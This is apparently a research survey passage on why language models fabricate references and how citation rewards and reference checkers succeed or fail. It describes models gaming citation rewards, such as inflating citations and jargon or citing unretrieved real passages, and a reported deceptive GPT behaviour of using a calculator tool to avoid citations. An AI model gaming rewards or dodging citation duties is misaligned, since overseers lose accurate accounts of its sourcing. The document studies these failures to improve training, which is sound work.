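The simplest capability explanation, that models have no basis for separating remembered references from invented ones, does not hold. A capability explanation remains plausible for small models and for invented references that closely resemble real ones. Chen and colleagues' comparison of a base and a post-trained version of Qwen3 30B also gives it some support, because post-training made little difference to accuracy when both versions had to give references in a fixed format. Asked for 15 references at a time, the base version got 32.5% of titles and 10.3% of author lists right, and the post-trained version got 34.4% and 9.1%.

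The reward explanation now has a plausible mechanism. Post-training can link a model's refusals to whether it recognizes something, but if graders don't look references up, the rewards do little to create that link for references. We lack evidence that a model had a usable signal about a particular reference and that its rewards kept it from acting on that signal.

Naboulsi probed only the final checkpoint, but researchers could run the same probe after every stage of training, on the same set of references and alongside a text-only classifier. If the AUC held steady while fabrication rose, that would mean the model kept the signal but training didn't teach it to use it, whereas a falling AUC would mean post-training had damaged the signal. The best probes so far miss about three in ten invented references while wrongly flagging one in ten real ones, so a model that relied on such a signal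 would still need an existence check to catch the rest.

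## What training with citation checks achieves

A developer can check a model's references against an outside record either by letting the model cite only sources that its search tool has returned, or by letting it write references from memory and then looking them up in a catalogue.

### Citing from a list or checking afterwards

A model that may cite only retrieved sources usually writes a short label instead of a full reference. The search tool labels each passage it returns, the model puts the label next to a claim, and software can fill in the title and authors from the stored record. Software can also spot an invented label immediately, because it matches nothing in the record. *MuninAI* (2026), which describes a framework for research agents, uses tagged references because models get DOIs wrong more often than any other part of a reference.

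This removes most non-existent references by construction but, as the legal research tools showed, it does not prevent unsupported citations.

A fixed list of sources can serve the same purpose without search. *Cite Pretrain* (2025) continues training a model on a fixed collection of documents so that it learns which title each passage belongs to, then restricts its citations to titles in that collection. This prevents the model from inventing titles, but it can still pick the wrong one and can't cite anything outside the collection.

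Looking up references after they are written works with any model. According to *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents* (2026), several systems that compare references with authoritative databases have consistently reduced both fabrication and errors in details such as page numbers. But these systems correct the references without changing the model.

A developer could also use the lookup as a reward in training. This would directly test whether models invent references because nobody checks them, but no published study appears to have done it for references written from memory. The main training studies give the model a search tool and compare its citations with what the tool returned.

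Training with citation checks goes back to WebGPT in 2021. DeepMind's GopherCite (2022) likewise backed its answers with word-for-word quotations from documents found by search. Both systems learned from people's preferences between whole answers. Later researchers introduced fine-grained rewards that score citations separately. *Verifiable by Design* (2024) trained models to quote from their pretraining text.

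### How DR Tulu's citation reward works

Shao, Asai and colleagues (2026), in *DR Tulu*, describe an open model with 8 billion parameters that searches the web and scientific papers, then writes long reports with citations. They started from Alibaba's Qwen3-8B and trained it to imitate about 16,000 examples, most of them written by GPT-5. In the reinforcement learning stage that followed, a model judge scored each report against a list of things a good answer should contain. A separate citation reward had these steps:

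1. Split the report into claims and record which identifiers each claim cites.
2. Calculate R, the share of cited identifiers that match a passage the search tools returned. If the report cites nothing, R is 0.
3. For each claim with a citation, have a judge read the cited passages and score their support for the claim (r) as 1 for full, 0.5 for partial or 0 for none. The judge also scores their relevance (p) as 1 or 0.
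4. For each claim without a citation, set p to 1. Set r to 1 if the claim needs no citation and to 0 if it does.
5. Combine r and p into a score f for each claim, average these scores, and add R.

The formulas for the last step are

$$f=\frac{2rp}{r+p},\qquad \text{reward}=0.6\,\bar f+0.4\,R$$

where f is 0 if r and p are both 0, and f̄ is the average over all claims. R is an existence check against the search record, and f̄ is mostly a support check.

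Suppose a short answer about a drug makes four claims:

| Claim | Citation | r | p | f |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The drug lowers blood pressure | A passage that confirms it | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| It does so in diabetics within a month | A passage that confirms all but the timing | 0.5 | 1 | 0.67 |
| The effect lasts five years | An invented identifier | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| High blood pressure is common | None, and none needed | 1 | 1 | 1 |

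This assumes that the judge gives no credit when there is no passage to read. The average of f is 0.67, and two of the three cited identifiers exist, so R is also 0.67. The reward is 0.6 × 0.67 + 0.4 × 0.67, or 0.67.

If the model deletes the invented identifier but keeps the claim, R rises to 1 and the reward to 0.80. If it drops the claim as well, the reward is 0.93. If it instead finds a passage that fully supports the claim, the reward is only slightly higher, at 0.95. The reward therefore encourages the model to leave out what it cannot source, which ordinary preference training may not do.

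However, citing a real but irrelevant passage for the five-year claim would score 0.80, the same as citing nothing. An *unsupported citation* therefore does not lower the model's score, and raises it if the judge wrongly accepts the citation. *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026), which uses the same weights of 0.6 and 0.4, gives its judge lenient instructions. They allow a rating of full support when the passage backs most of the claim, and partial support even when the passage contradicts a small part of it.

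The penalty for one invented identifier also shrinks as the report gets longer. DR Tulu's reports on one benchmark averaged about 36 citations. If each citation had a different identifier, inventing one would lower the reward by only about 0.01 through R, plus whatever its claim would have earned with a real source.

### What changed during DR Tulu's training

Shao and colleagues measured citation quality on a benchmark of questions about scientific literature. Precision measures how well the citations support their claims, and recall measures how many of the claims that need support have it. The last column shows how much of the required content the answers covered.

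| System | Citation precision | Citation recall | Content covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B with DR Tulu's search tools | 53.7 | 40.3 | 42.8 |
| DR Tulu after imitation | 65.3 | 51.6 | 81.4 |
| DR Tulu after reinforcement learning | 90.5 | 71.6 | 92.4 |
| GPT-5 with DR Tulu's search tools | 42.5 | 33.7 | 74.9 |
| OpenAI Deep Research | 77.4 | 43.1 | 91.5 |
| Ai2 ScholarQA | 92.4 | 81.2 | 88.1 |

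The first three rows use the same tools, so search alone can't explain the improvement. GPT-5 is a much stronger model than Qwen3-8B, yet its citations were worse with the same tools. Training therefore added something that search and general ability had not. Other methods can also produce good citations. Ai2 ScholarQA, which had the best citation scores, is a fixed procedure built around Claude Sonnet that collects all its sources before writing.

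These scores mainly measure support. They don't show how often each system cited something that did not exist.

The citation reward's share of the improvement is also unclear. Reinforcement learning raised citation precision by 25 points and recall by 20, but it rewarded content, searching and formatting at the same time. To isolate the citation reward, Shao and colleagues took the model after 650 training steps and trained two copies for another 650, one with the reward and one without. The copy with the reward scored 86.4 on the literature benchmark, and the other scored 86.7. Citation precision and recall make up half of that score, so a large drop in citation quality would probably have lowered it noticeably.

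But both copies had already trained with the citation reward for 650 steps, so the experiment shows only that the model kept its citation habits for a while after the reward stopped. It doesn't show that the model would have learned them without the reward. In the main run, the researchers also switched the reward off at step 650, then restored it for steps 3,350 to 4,000 because citation performance had dropped. This suggests the reward matters and its effect fades slowly.

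A comparison made for another purpose suggests the same thing. Shao and colleagues trained an earlier version for 500 steps with each of three kinds of grading criteria. Scores on the literature benchmark rose by 7 to 10 points in every case, while scores on the other three mostly fell slightly. The citation reward could explain this, since only the literature benchmark scored citations, but so could the training questions, which were all about scientific literature. A run without the citation reward would settle the question.

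The answers did not become less complete as their citations improved. The main drawback was training time, which Shao and colleagues found increased dramatically because the citation reward needed so many calls to the judge.

Checking that each reference exists in an outside catalogue would add a similar burden. DR Tulu generated 256 reports at each training step. With 36 references in each, that is about 9,200 lookups per step, or 37 million over the run. At one lookup per second, the lookups for one step would take more than two and a half hours. A developer would need a local copy of the catalogue, whereas comparing identifiers with the search record takes almost no time.

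### Failing a whole review for one reference

Su, Guo and colleagues (2026) use a much harsher rule in *InternReviewner & InternAdvocate*. They trained two 30-billion-parameter models, one to review computer science papers and the other to write the authors' replies. The models search a local index of 593,092 arXiv papers and end each text with a reference list. If the title and arXiv number of even one reference do not match a paper in the search log, the whole attempt gets −1 for grounding.

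Training also rewards each attempt for resembling what a human expert wrote, following the required format, making a moderate number of searches, and matching the citations in the text to the reference list. The researchers skipped imitation training, partly because human reviews contain no record of searches to imitate.

They gave the untrained models the same search tool and instructions. The table shows average grounding scores:

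| Model | Reviews | Replies |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −0.78 | −0.90 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | −0.66 | −0.84 |
| GPT-5.2 | −0.46 | −0.70 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking, the starting model | −0.82 | −0.70 |
| Trained model for that task | 0.86 | 0.86 |

The share of reviews with no ungrounded references rose from about 9% to 93%, assuming each such review scores +1. The paper does not state that score, but the positive averages imply it. The starting model had usually searched about as much as it should, so it had sources available but cited other papers anyway.

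The improvement for individual references is large, but smaller than the difference in scores, because a single bad reference is enough for a review to fail. If each review had three references and errors were independent, a clean rate of 9% would mean that 45% of references were grounded, and a rate of 93% would mean that about 98% were.

A citation counts as ungrounded if the search did not return the paper, even if the paper is real and the model remembers it from pretraining. A model reviewing a paper on language models might well cite a famous earlier paper without looking it up, and this could account for many of the failures by GPT-5.2 and the others. Su and colleagues show that a model can learn to cite only what it has retrieved, but they do not separate real papers from invented ones, so their result does not show how much fabrication this prevented. They still see an occasional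 fabricated citation or misattributed claim.

They also didn't train a version without the −1 penalty. The other rewards probably improved referencing in general, but only the penalty depends on whether a cited paper is in the search log, so it is the most likely cause of the improvement in grounding.

The models learned the format and the right amount of searching within about 100 steps, while grounding kept improving through most of the 800 steps. Su and colleagues attribute the slower improvement in grounding to the difficulty of the task. The rule may also have slowed learning, since a review with one ungrounded reference gets the same −1 as a review with four. DR Tulu's reward would rise with each ungrounded reference removed.

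Training with citation checks seems to do little harm to quality. People preferred the trained model's review to a human-written one in 85% of comparisons, compared with 80% for the starting model and 90% for GPT-5.2. For replies, the figure rose from 70% to 80%. All the published percentages are multiples of five, which is consistent with as few as 20 comparisons per model, so the gain for reviews could come from a single comparison. The training reduces coverage somewhat by design, because the reward typically limits a review to two to five references and discourages citing relevant papers from memory.

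### Choosing the right paper from real ones

In *ATTRICITE*, Choi, Guo and colleagues (2026) give a model with 4 billion parameters a passage from a published paper with one citation removed. The model can take up to five actions to search the Semantic Scholar index, inspect results and select a paper. It can select only a paper that a search has returned, so it cannot fabricate a reference. The results therefore show what training can add when fabrication is already impossible.

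The reward is 1 if the model selects the paper that the original authors cited and 0 otherwise. Choi and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B on 350 passages from 2024 and tested it on 299 passages from 2025. None of the test passages cited a paper that was a target in the 2024 data. With the same tools, the model found the right paper 49.4% of the time before training and 59.8% after. Because the test set was small, the gain is uncertain, but it was probably between 6 and 15 points.

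They also recorded whether the right paper had appeared in any of the search results. Accuracy is then the product of two rates:

$$\text{accuracy}=P(\text{found})\times P(\text{selected}\mid\text{found})$$

The first rate rose from 58.6% to 68.1%, and the second from 84.2% to 87.7%. If only the first had changed, accuracy would have reached 57.4%, so about 8 of the 10.4 points gained came from better searching. Much of what the model learned from the reward was how to use the search tool, so the effects of the reward and the tool are hard to separate completely.

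Training also raised accuracy on 143 biomedical passages from 42.9% to 54.1%, even though the model had trained only on computer science. But Gemma 4 31B, a larger model without this training, reached 72.0% on the main test. Using a more capable model helped more than the reward did in finding the right source, which fits the capability explanation.

In about 40% of cases, the trained model still failed to name the paper that the original passage cited. Some of its other choices may have been good sources, because the test accepts only one paper per passage. Others would be unsupported citations in a published text. The test also leaves out papers that a simple search could not find, so accuracy would probably be lower in ordinary use.

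There is no reward for abstaining, so restricting the model to real papers solves the problem of existence but keeps the incentive to guess.

### Rewarding a model for admitting that a search failed

Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *To Answer or to Abstain*, add the missing incentive to abstain. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on questions that require combining facts from several Wikipedia passages. A correct answer earns a reward of 1 and a wrong answer earns 0. If the model says it doesn't have enough information, it earns a reward that depends on the question.

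To set that reward, they first measured p, the share of attempts at the question that an ordinary version of the model got right, and counted any share below 5% as 5%. The basic reward for abstaining is

$$r_{\text{abstain}}=1-p^{\gamma}$$

where γ is a setting between 0 and 1 that the paper calls the "courage" factor. At γ = 1, abstaining on a question with a 30% success rate earns 0.70, far more than the 0.30 the model can expect from answering. At γ = 0.2, abstaining earns only 0.21, so answering is better. The balance tips at a success rate of about 25%. During training, the method also lowers the reward if the model is abstaining more often than these estimates predict, and raises it if the model is abstaining less often.

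The table gives averages over three question sets for models that first learned to search by imitation. The share of wrong answers is the share left after subtracting correct answers and abstentions.

| Reward for abstaining | Correct | Wrong | Abstained | Correct when it answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.2% | 43.6% | 1.2% | 55.9% |
| Fixed at 0.2 | 48.8% | 27.3% | 23.9% | 64.9% |
| Fixed at 0.4 | 46.9% | 19.3% | 33.8% | 70.8% |
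| Adjusted to the question, γ = 0.2 | 52.9% | 27.9% | 19.2% | 66.2% |

The adjusted reward reduced the model's correct answers by 2.3 points and its wrong answers by 15.7 points, avoiding nearly seven errors for each correct answer lost. A fixed reward of 0.2 avoided about as many errors but lost almost three times as many correct answers. All these versions of the model could search, so the difference comes from the reward.

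This is evidence for the argument about benchmarks. With no reward for abstaining, the model almost never abstained, even when its searches had failed. Changing only the scoring rule made it abstain on about a fifth of the questions. This shows that the model could have avoided some of its guessing with the knowledge and tools it already had. It doesn't show that ordinary rewards removed an existing habit of abstaining, because the model had no such habit after imitation training.

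However, simply adding credit for "I don't know" can teach a model to abstain almost every time. When Zhang and colleagues skipped the imitation stage, a fixed reward of only 0.05 led the model to abstain on 99.9% of questions. In theory, it should have answered whenever it had more than a 5% chance of being right, and without the reward it learned to answer 49% of questions correctly. Zhang and colleagues suggest that refusing is much easier to learn than a search with several steps. A model that rarely succeeds early in training can learn to take the small but certain reward, and once it stops searching, it no longer receives the larger rewards that would teach it to answer.

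Adding unanswerable questions to the training data didn't reliably teach models to abstain either. When 30% of the questions were unanswerable, the model without imitation training abstained 52% of the time, while the model with it abstained less than 2% of the time.

Nobody has yet applied this method to lists of references. Zhang and colleagues did reward their model for citing documents that covered every step of its reasoning, and they penalized irrelevant citations so that it could not gain by citing everything. But they report results only for the answers, which were a few words long. For a reference list, a developer could estimate p separately for each work and reward the model for leaving out works it is unlikely to get right.

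### What the trained models do without search

None of these four studies reports how often its trained model invents references when it has no search tool. Shao and colleagues varied the maximum number of tool calls from 1 to 15 but did not try zero. In Choi and colleagues' setup, the model could not answer without a search result.

This matters because people also use models offline, where a habit of citing could do harm, as it may have in the *ResearchMath-14K* tests.

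DR Tulu's rewards could encourage such a habit. If every search fails, a report without citations and a report that cites an invented identifier both have an R of 0. But a separate formatting reward gives 0.3 points for having at least one citation, whether or not the cited source exists. The report with the invented identifier would therefore earn more, unless the content judge penalized it.

Something close to this happened by accident when Shao and colleagues ran out of credit for their web search service during training, and the service returned only errors for some time. The model's general performance kept improving, but they don't report what it cited during those training steps. Su and colleagues' rule would work better here, since any reference the search had not returned would trigger the −1.

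Researchers could test this by turning off search, asking each model the same questions before and after training, and looking up every reference. A model that has learned to cite only what it has found should give few references or none, while one that has learned that good answers contain citations should fabricate more references than it did before training.

*MuninAI* includes a related test, which withholds the document collection and measures whether the system abstains, but it tests an agent framework, not the effect of a citation reward. When Anthropic gave its models prompts that called for abilities they did not have, Claude Mythos Preview avoided making things up in 84.8% of cases, compared with 26.0% for Claude Opus 4.6, according to *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of the company's report on Mythos Preview. The earlier models often wrote out fake tool calls and results.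 The improvement suggests that training can teach a model to notice that a tool is missing, though the test did not involve references.

### What developers say about their own models

The large developers' public statements are mostly about general factual accuracy. *Honesty & Hallucinations* reports that Claude Mythos Preview answered 70.2% of SimpleQA Verified questions correctly, compared with about 46% for Opus 4.6. That result does not show how often either model invents references.

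OpenAI's report on GPT-5.4 Thinking includes a test for a deceptive behaviour called "Uses Calculator Tool to Avoid Citations", which the company had previously observed in GPT-5.1 Thinking. Judging by the name, this behaviour involves avoiding a duty to cite rather than inventing a source. It is still a warning for anyone who trains models with citation rewards, because a model can find a way around a demand for citations.

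Smaller companies make stronger claims. DeSci's *Zero hallucinated citations* says that the company's research product, SciWeave, invented none of the thousands of papers it cited, while GPT-5.2 invented 59% and Claude Opus 4.6 invented 62%. A rate of zero is plausible for a system that can cite only papers in a database. The figures for the other two models are less informative, because DeSci sells SciWeave and the models' rates would depend heavily on whether they could search.

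Developers' figures can also differ widely depending on whether they measure accuracy by claim or by answer. According to the newsletter writer karozieminski, OpenAI's results showed that individual claims from GPT-5.5 were about 23% more likely to be right than those from GPT-5.4. Its answers were only 3% less likely to contain an error, because the newer model put more facts into each one.

The same thing could happen with references. If a model invents 5% of its references and gives ten per answer, about 40% of its answers contain an invented one, assuming independent errors. If training cuts the rate to 4% but the model now gives twelve references per answer, about 39% still do. A citation reward that also encourages longer reference lists could therefore make each reference more reliable but leave answers about as likely to contain a fake one.

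## Where citation checks fail or are gamed

A citation reward can fail because the model learns to earn it without sound sources, or because the checker misjudges references. Either way, training teaches the model to do something other than cite accurately.

### Citations that only look right

In *Better Call Reward*, Sahoo and Shenk (2026) used a deliberately extreme reward to train Qwen3-8B on yes-or-no legal questions. The reward counted an answer's citations, legal jargon and words, and gave citations the most weight. It did not depend on whether the answer was right or the cited cases existed.

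On 320 new questions, citations per answer rose from 0.056 to 0.609. Answers also grew from 107 to 193 words, but length explains only a small part of the rise, because the model cited about six times as often per word. Accuracy fell from 50% to 7%, mainly because most answers no longer gave a readable yes or no. The reward favored answers longer than the length limit allowed, and the yes or no was supposed to come last, so the limit may have cut it off.

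Sahoo and Shenk also tested whether a simple format check would catch bad citations. A full citation passed if it named a known series of law reports and had a plausible volume, page and year. A bare case name passed if each party's name had at least three letters. The trained model produced 12 case names, 8 of them distinct, in answers to a separate set of 84 questions, and all 12 passed. *Boxx v. Long* appeared five times. *Bowers v. Hardy* looks like a garbled version of *Bowers v. Hardwick*, a real Supreme Court case.

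This does not show how many of the cases were invented. The software kept only one word per party, so "Shoe v. Washington" is probably a correct citation to *International Shoe v. Washington*. Sahoo and Shenk caution that someone would have to check each name against the full answer and a case database before calling it a fabrication. They also trained only one model, once.

One proposed fix is to count only citations that a case database confirms. That would remove the reward for inventing cases, but a model could still earn reward by listing famous cases that have nothing to do with the question. Fabricated references would then be replaced by real citations that don't support the answer.

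### Citing real sources the model never retrieved

A model can also be rewarded for citing a real source that played no part in its research. In *HERALD*, Liu, Cui and colleagues (2026) tested for this in a reward for models that search a fixed collection of passages. They changed one thing in each recorded attempt at a question and scored it again. If the score did not fall, the reward had failed to penalize the change.

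The reward gave a lower score every time the researchers replaced a citation with one to a passage that did not exist. But when they substituted a citation to a real passage that the model had never retrieved, up to 6.7% of the altered attempts scored at least as well as the originals. The reward included a small penalty for such citations, but gains elsewhere in the score could outweigh it.

A larger penalty for citing anything the model's searches had not returned fixed the problem. None of the substitutions then succeeded on the 593 questions tested, which suggests a true success rate below about 0.5%. Adding a larger set of penalties worked less well, with up to 3.4% of substitutions succeeding. One of the extra penalties applied to citations that human annotators had not listed as support. If the original answer had already incurred that penalty, the substitution could remove it and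 raise the score.

Liu and colleagues then trained one model with the original reward and another with the repaired one. The repaired reward improved citation precision by 2.0 percentage points. But the new penalty applied in only 18 of 58,368 training attempts, and the model cited unretrieved passages no less often afterwards. Each reward had only one training run, so the gain could easily be due to chance. The repair closes a loophole that this model rarely used, so it may matter more for a model that has learned to exploit it. The repair also doesn't check whether a retrieved passage supports the claim.

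### How often checkers are wrong

When a model writes references from memory, a developer has no search record to compare them with, so they need a checker that can recognize any real work. Two benchmarks from 2026 measure how well checkers do this.

In *HALLMARK*, Kim, Brendel and Reizinger (2026) assembled 2,526 references, of which 1,036 are correct and the rest contain one of 14 kinds of error. Most of the correct ones cite machine learning papers from 2021 to 2023. They made most of the faulty references by having a language model invent them or by altering real ones, for example by swapping in another paper's authors. Another 108 faulty references came from documented incidents. The table shows how some of the checkers performed on 1,119 of the references.

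| Checker | Faulty references caught | Correct references wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| DOI lookup alone | 21.8% | 4.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, no search | 47.6% | 5.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, no search | 91.6% | 16.1% |
| GPT-5.1, no search | 83.7% | 41.1% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, no search | 91.1% | 70.2% |
| GPT-5.1 with database lookups | 96.7% | 47.8% |
| Rule-based program, then Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99.0% | 3.7% |

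The rule-based program in the last row has the best result, but Kim and colleagues developed it alongside the benchmark and treat its score as an upper bound. It compares each reference with bibliographic databases and passes only those it cannot verify or rule out, about a fifth of the total, to a language model that can make further lookups.

GPT-5.1 still wrongly flagged real papers when it had access to databases, because it tended to flag a reference as soon as one database had no match, and every database has gaps. To isolate this effect, Kim and colleagues applied different rules to the same lookups in three databases. A rule that flagged a reference when any one database lacked its title was wrong about 73% of correct references. Requiring all three to lack the title reduced this to 5%, but caught only 25% of faulty references, because many of those have real titles with other details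 wrong. The rule-based program also checks for contradictions between a reference and its database record, which catches most of the remaining faulty references.

A checker that treats an error message as "no such paper" will flag real works whenever a database is down or refuses access. During the tests, one database rejected the researchers' access key, and another began requiring a key in early 2026.

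Shi, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *CiteAudit*, used a larger collection of 6,475 real and 2,967 fake references. They made the fakes in one part by altering real references. The real and fake references in the other part came from actual manuscripts, and the researchers checked them by hand. Their own checker searches the web, compares the results with the reference, and consults Google Scholar and publishers' pages if the two don't match. The rates below are calculated from their published counts.

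| Checker | Fakes caught, altered set | False alarms, altered set | Fakes caught, manuscripts | False alarms, manuscripts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shi and colleagues' checker | 97.1% | 3.8% | 95.1% | 5.2% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 75.2% | 14.2% | 75.2% | 14.3% |
| GPTZero, a commercial tool | 72.4% | 17.4% | 72.4% | 47.0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 91.4% | 0% | 78.4% | 47.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 99.0% | 93.8% | 74.7% | 26.2% |

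Shi and colleagues argue that the altered references are realistic because GPTZero caught the same share of fakes in the altered set as in the manuscripts. That comparison leaves out false alarms. GPT-5.2 wrongly flagged none of the 3,586 real references in the altered set but nearly half of the real references from manuscripts, which are messier and often incomplete. A developer who tested GPT-5.2 only on the altered set would have seen no false alarms.

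Kim and colleagues found the opposite change with another checker, GPT-5.1 using their rule-based program as a tool. It wrongly flagged 47% of correct references in the main benchmark but only 4.5% in a set of ChatGPT references that Walters and Wilder had checked by hand. The real works in that set were journal articles that databases cover well. False-alarm rates therefore depend heavily on which works a model cites, so a developer would have to measure them on references like the ones that model produces.

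Both benchmarks also count some citations of real works as errors because a detail is wrong, such as the conference where a paper appeared. When Kim and colleagues instead counted a flag on any of four such error types as a false accusation, a different checker ranked first.

### When a flag is worth trusting

The value of a flag also depends on how common fabrication is. If a share b of references are fabricated, and the checker catches a share d of those and wrongly flags a share f of real ones, then

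$$P(\text{fabricated}\mid\text{flagged})=\frac{b\,d}{b\,d+(1-b)\,f}$$

Kim and colleagues take 2% as a realistic rate of fabrication for papers submitted to a conference. At that rate, only 16% of the flags from Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best-performing checker they had not designed, would be correct, compared with 4% for GPT-5.1 without search.

They therefore recommend that a person review every flag before anyone acts on it. If reviewers have little time and fabrication is rare, they advise choosing a checker with few false alarms, even if it misses more fabrications. Catching more is worth the extra false alarms if fabrication is common, as it may be when authors check their own drafts, or if a missed fabrication would have serious consequences and people will examine the flags anyway. For papers from the past twelve months, they found no checker reliable unless its prompt reminded the model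 when its training data ends. The machine learning conference ICLR used an automated checker in 2026 and rejected papers with confirmed fabrications, but it too reported a significant number of false alarms.

Nobody can review each flag during training, but fabrication may be much more common at first. Suppose a checker catches 95% of fabricated references and wrongly flags 5% of real ones, close to the results of Shi and colleagues' checker on manuscripts. If the model invents 20% of its references, 83% of the flags are correct. If training reduces that to 2%, only 28% are correct, so the checker would mostly penalize real references.

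### A checker that changed during the study

Naboulsi's validation test was easy enough that it could make a weak checker look accurate. Of its 50 hand-labelled references, 88% were real, so a checker that approved everything would have agreed with the labels 88% of the time. The database lookup alone agreed 46% of the time, partly because it could not distinguish an invented work from one its databases lacked. Adding the judge, a language model with web search, raised agreement to 96%.

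Naboulsi then labelled 150 references from the main study, oversampling those likely to be fabricated. The system's accuracy was 71.9%, compared with 54.6% for approving every reference. It caught 78% of the fabricated references, but 12 of the 60 it called fabricated after the judge's review were real.

The database lookup also wrongly confirmed some references; of 20 it had confirmed, only 12 were real by hand label. One cause is that a wrong identifier can lead to a different real work. The judge had never examined the confirmed references, so Naboulsi had it check 6,852 of them, and it classed 27% as fabricated. A developer who used the lookup alone as a reward would have given those references full credit.

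The judge's standards also shifted. It labeled 37% of references fabricated in its first 16,500 verdicts and 49% in the next 7,500, although the mix of models and questions had hardly changed. The amount of checking it reported fell during the second period and later recovered, but the share it labeled fabricated stayed at about 50%. When Naboulsi had it judge 500 earlier references again, about one in six verdicts changed. Naboulsi could not establish what caused the drift, but it did not seem to distort the comparison between training stages.

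In reinforcement learning, such a shift would change the reward even if the model's behaviour stayed the same. A developer might see the reward fall and conclude that the model had begun inventing more references. The developer could detect the shift by running the checker on a fixed set of hand-labelled references throughout training.

### What false alarms do to a reward

Even a low false-alarm rate adds up over a long reference list. If a checker wrongly flags each real reference with probability f and its errors are independent, the chance that it flags at least one of n real references is

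$$P(\text{at least one false alarm})=1-(1-f)^n$$

| Real references in the answer | f = 1% | f = 5% | f = 15% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5% | 23% | 56% |
| 10 | 10% | 40% | 80% |
| 20 | 18% | 64% | 96% |

If the checker wrongly flags 5% of real references, it will wrongly flag 64% of answers that contain 20 real references. To wrongly flag fewer than 5% of those answers, its error rate per reference would have to be under about 0.26%. In these two benchmarks, only GPT-5.2 on the tidy references achieved that.

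This would be a serious problem for an all-or-nothing penalty like the one that trained InternReviewer. That system compared references with its own search log, so it avoided the gaps in outside catalogues. Suppose instead that a developer checks references written from memory, and gives an answer 1 if the checker flags nothing and −1 otherwise. With a 5% false-alarm rate and a 95% detection rate, the average scores would be:

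| References in the answer | Average score |
|---|---|
| 19 real and 1 invented | −0.96 |
| 20 real | −0.28 |
| 5 real | 0.55 |
| None | 1.00 |

Replacing the invented reference with a real one raises the score by 0.68, but dropping 15 of the 20 real references then raises it by another 0.83. The model would learn to cite less, whether or not its references are real. A separate reward for thorough sourcing could counteract this, but if it only counts citations, it brings back the incentive to invent them.

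Scoring the share of references that pass, as part of DR Tulu's reward does, is more forgiving. An answer with 20 real references would average 95% of the available credit. But if one of the 20 were invented, the average would fall by only 4.5 points, about as much as the score varies by chance from one answer to the next. The model would need many more attempts to learn from so small a drop.

### Why obscure work suffers most

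It is unrealistic to assume that errors are independent, because false alarms will tend to fall on works that databases cover poorly. Suppose the checker wrongly flags 1% of famous papers and 20% of obscure ones. An answer that cites 20 famous papers has an 18% chance of at least one false alarm. If five of the 20 are obscure, the chance rises to 72%. A model could therefore raise its reward considerably by citing only famous work, even where an obscure paper is the better source.

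The same thing happens when the reward scores each reference separately. If p is again the chance that the work exists and L the penalty for a flagged reference, false alarms change the earlier formula for the average value of citing it to

$$1-\left[p f+(1-p)d\right](1+L)$$

With p at 90%, d at 95% and L at 3, citing a famous paper is worth 0.58 points. Citing an obscure paper, which has a 20% false-alarm rate, is worth −0.10, so the model scores higher by leaving it out, even though it is equally likely to be right about both. With no false alarms, citing either paper would be worth 0.62.

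Liu and colleagues' analysis of their penalty helps show when a false alarm on an obscure paper would affect training. The algorithm they used scores each attempt at a question relative to the other attempts, so a penalty that applies equally to all of them cancels out. The false alarm would have no effect if every attempt cited the paper. If only some did, the attempts that left it out would score higher, and training would favour leaving it out.

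One remedy is for the checker to mark such references "unresolved" and give them neither credit nor penalty. Similarly, Kim and colleagues' program sends a reference to a person when only one database lacks it. Training could apply the penalty only when the checker finds a contradiction, such as a DOI that belongs to another paper. This would protect obscure work, but if another part of the reward favoured citations, a model could earn that part without risking a penalty by inventing sources of a kind that no database covers.

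### What remains hard to check

Unreported court decisions are hard to check because they are missing from the official law reports. Naboulsi left out state courts because the main free database of US case law covers only some of their unreported decisions. The judge could not use that database even for federal cases, and it settled nearly half of its legal references with a single lookup, rating 90% of those real. A single search may confirm that a case with that name exists without confirming that the cited volume and page belong to it, so the study may have undercounted invented legal references.

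Access was more often the problem in medicine. When the judge re-examined references that databases had confirmed, it could not reach a verdict on 3.6% of the medical ones and 2.2% of those in other sciences. In about a quarter of the unresolved medical cases, it reported that a website had blocked it. These shares are small, but paywalls are a much bigger obstacle to checking whether a source supports a claim, because that may require the full text.

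References to new papers are also difficult to check. Without search, GPT-5.1 wrongly flagged 41% of correct references in the main HALLMARK test, but 76% of correct references to papers from 2024 and 2025, many of which appeared after its training data ended. Searching does not always help, because databases take time to add new work.

Databases can also contain works that do not exist, such as the copied fabrications that Zhao and colleagues found. If a developer rewarded references that appear in such a database, the model could be rewarded for citing the fabricated works in it.

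People can resolve some of these cases, but slowly. When a database had no match for a reference, *Testing Our Foundations* counted it as fabricated only after repeated manual searches, and only if some of its details could be shown to be false. A training run that checks thousands of references at every step could apply that standard to only a small sample.

HALLMARK and CiteAudit test only whether a cited work exists and whether its details are right, so a checker could get a perfect score on both while approving every citation of a real work that doesn't support the claim. Naboulsi's judge had a label for this mistake but never used it in almost 32,000 verdicts, even though the models it was judging had surely made the mistake at least once.
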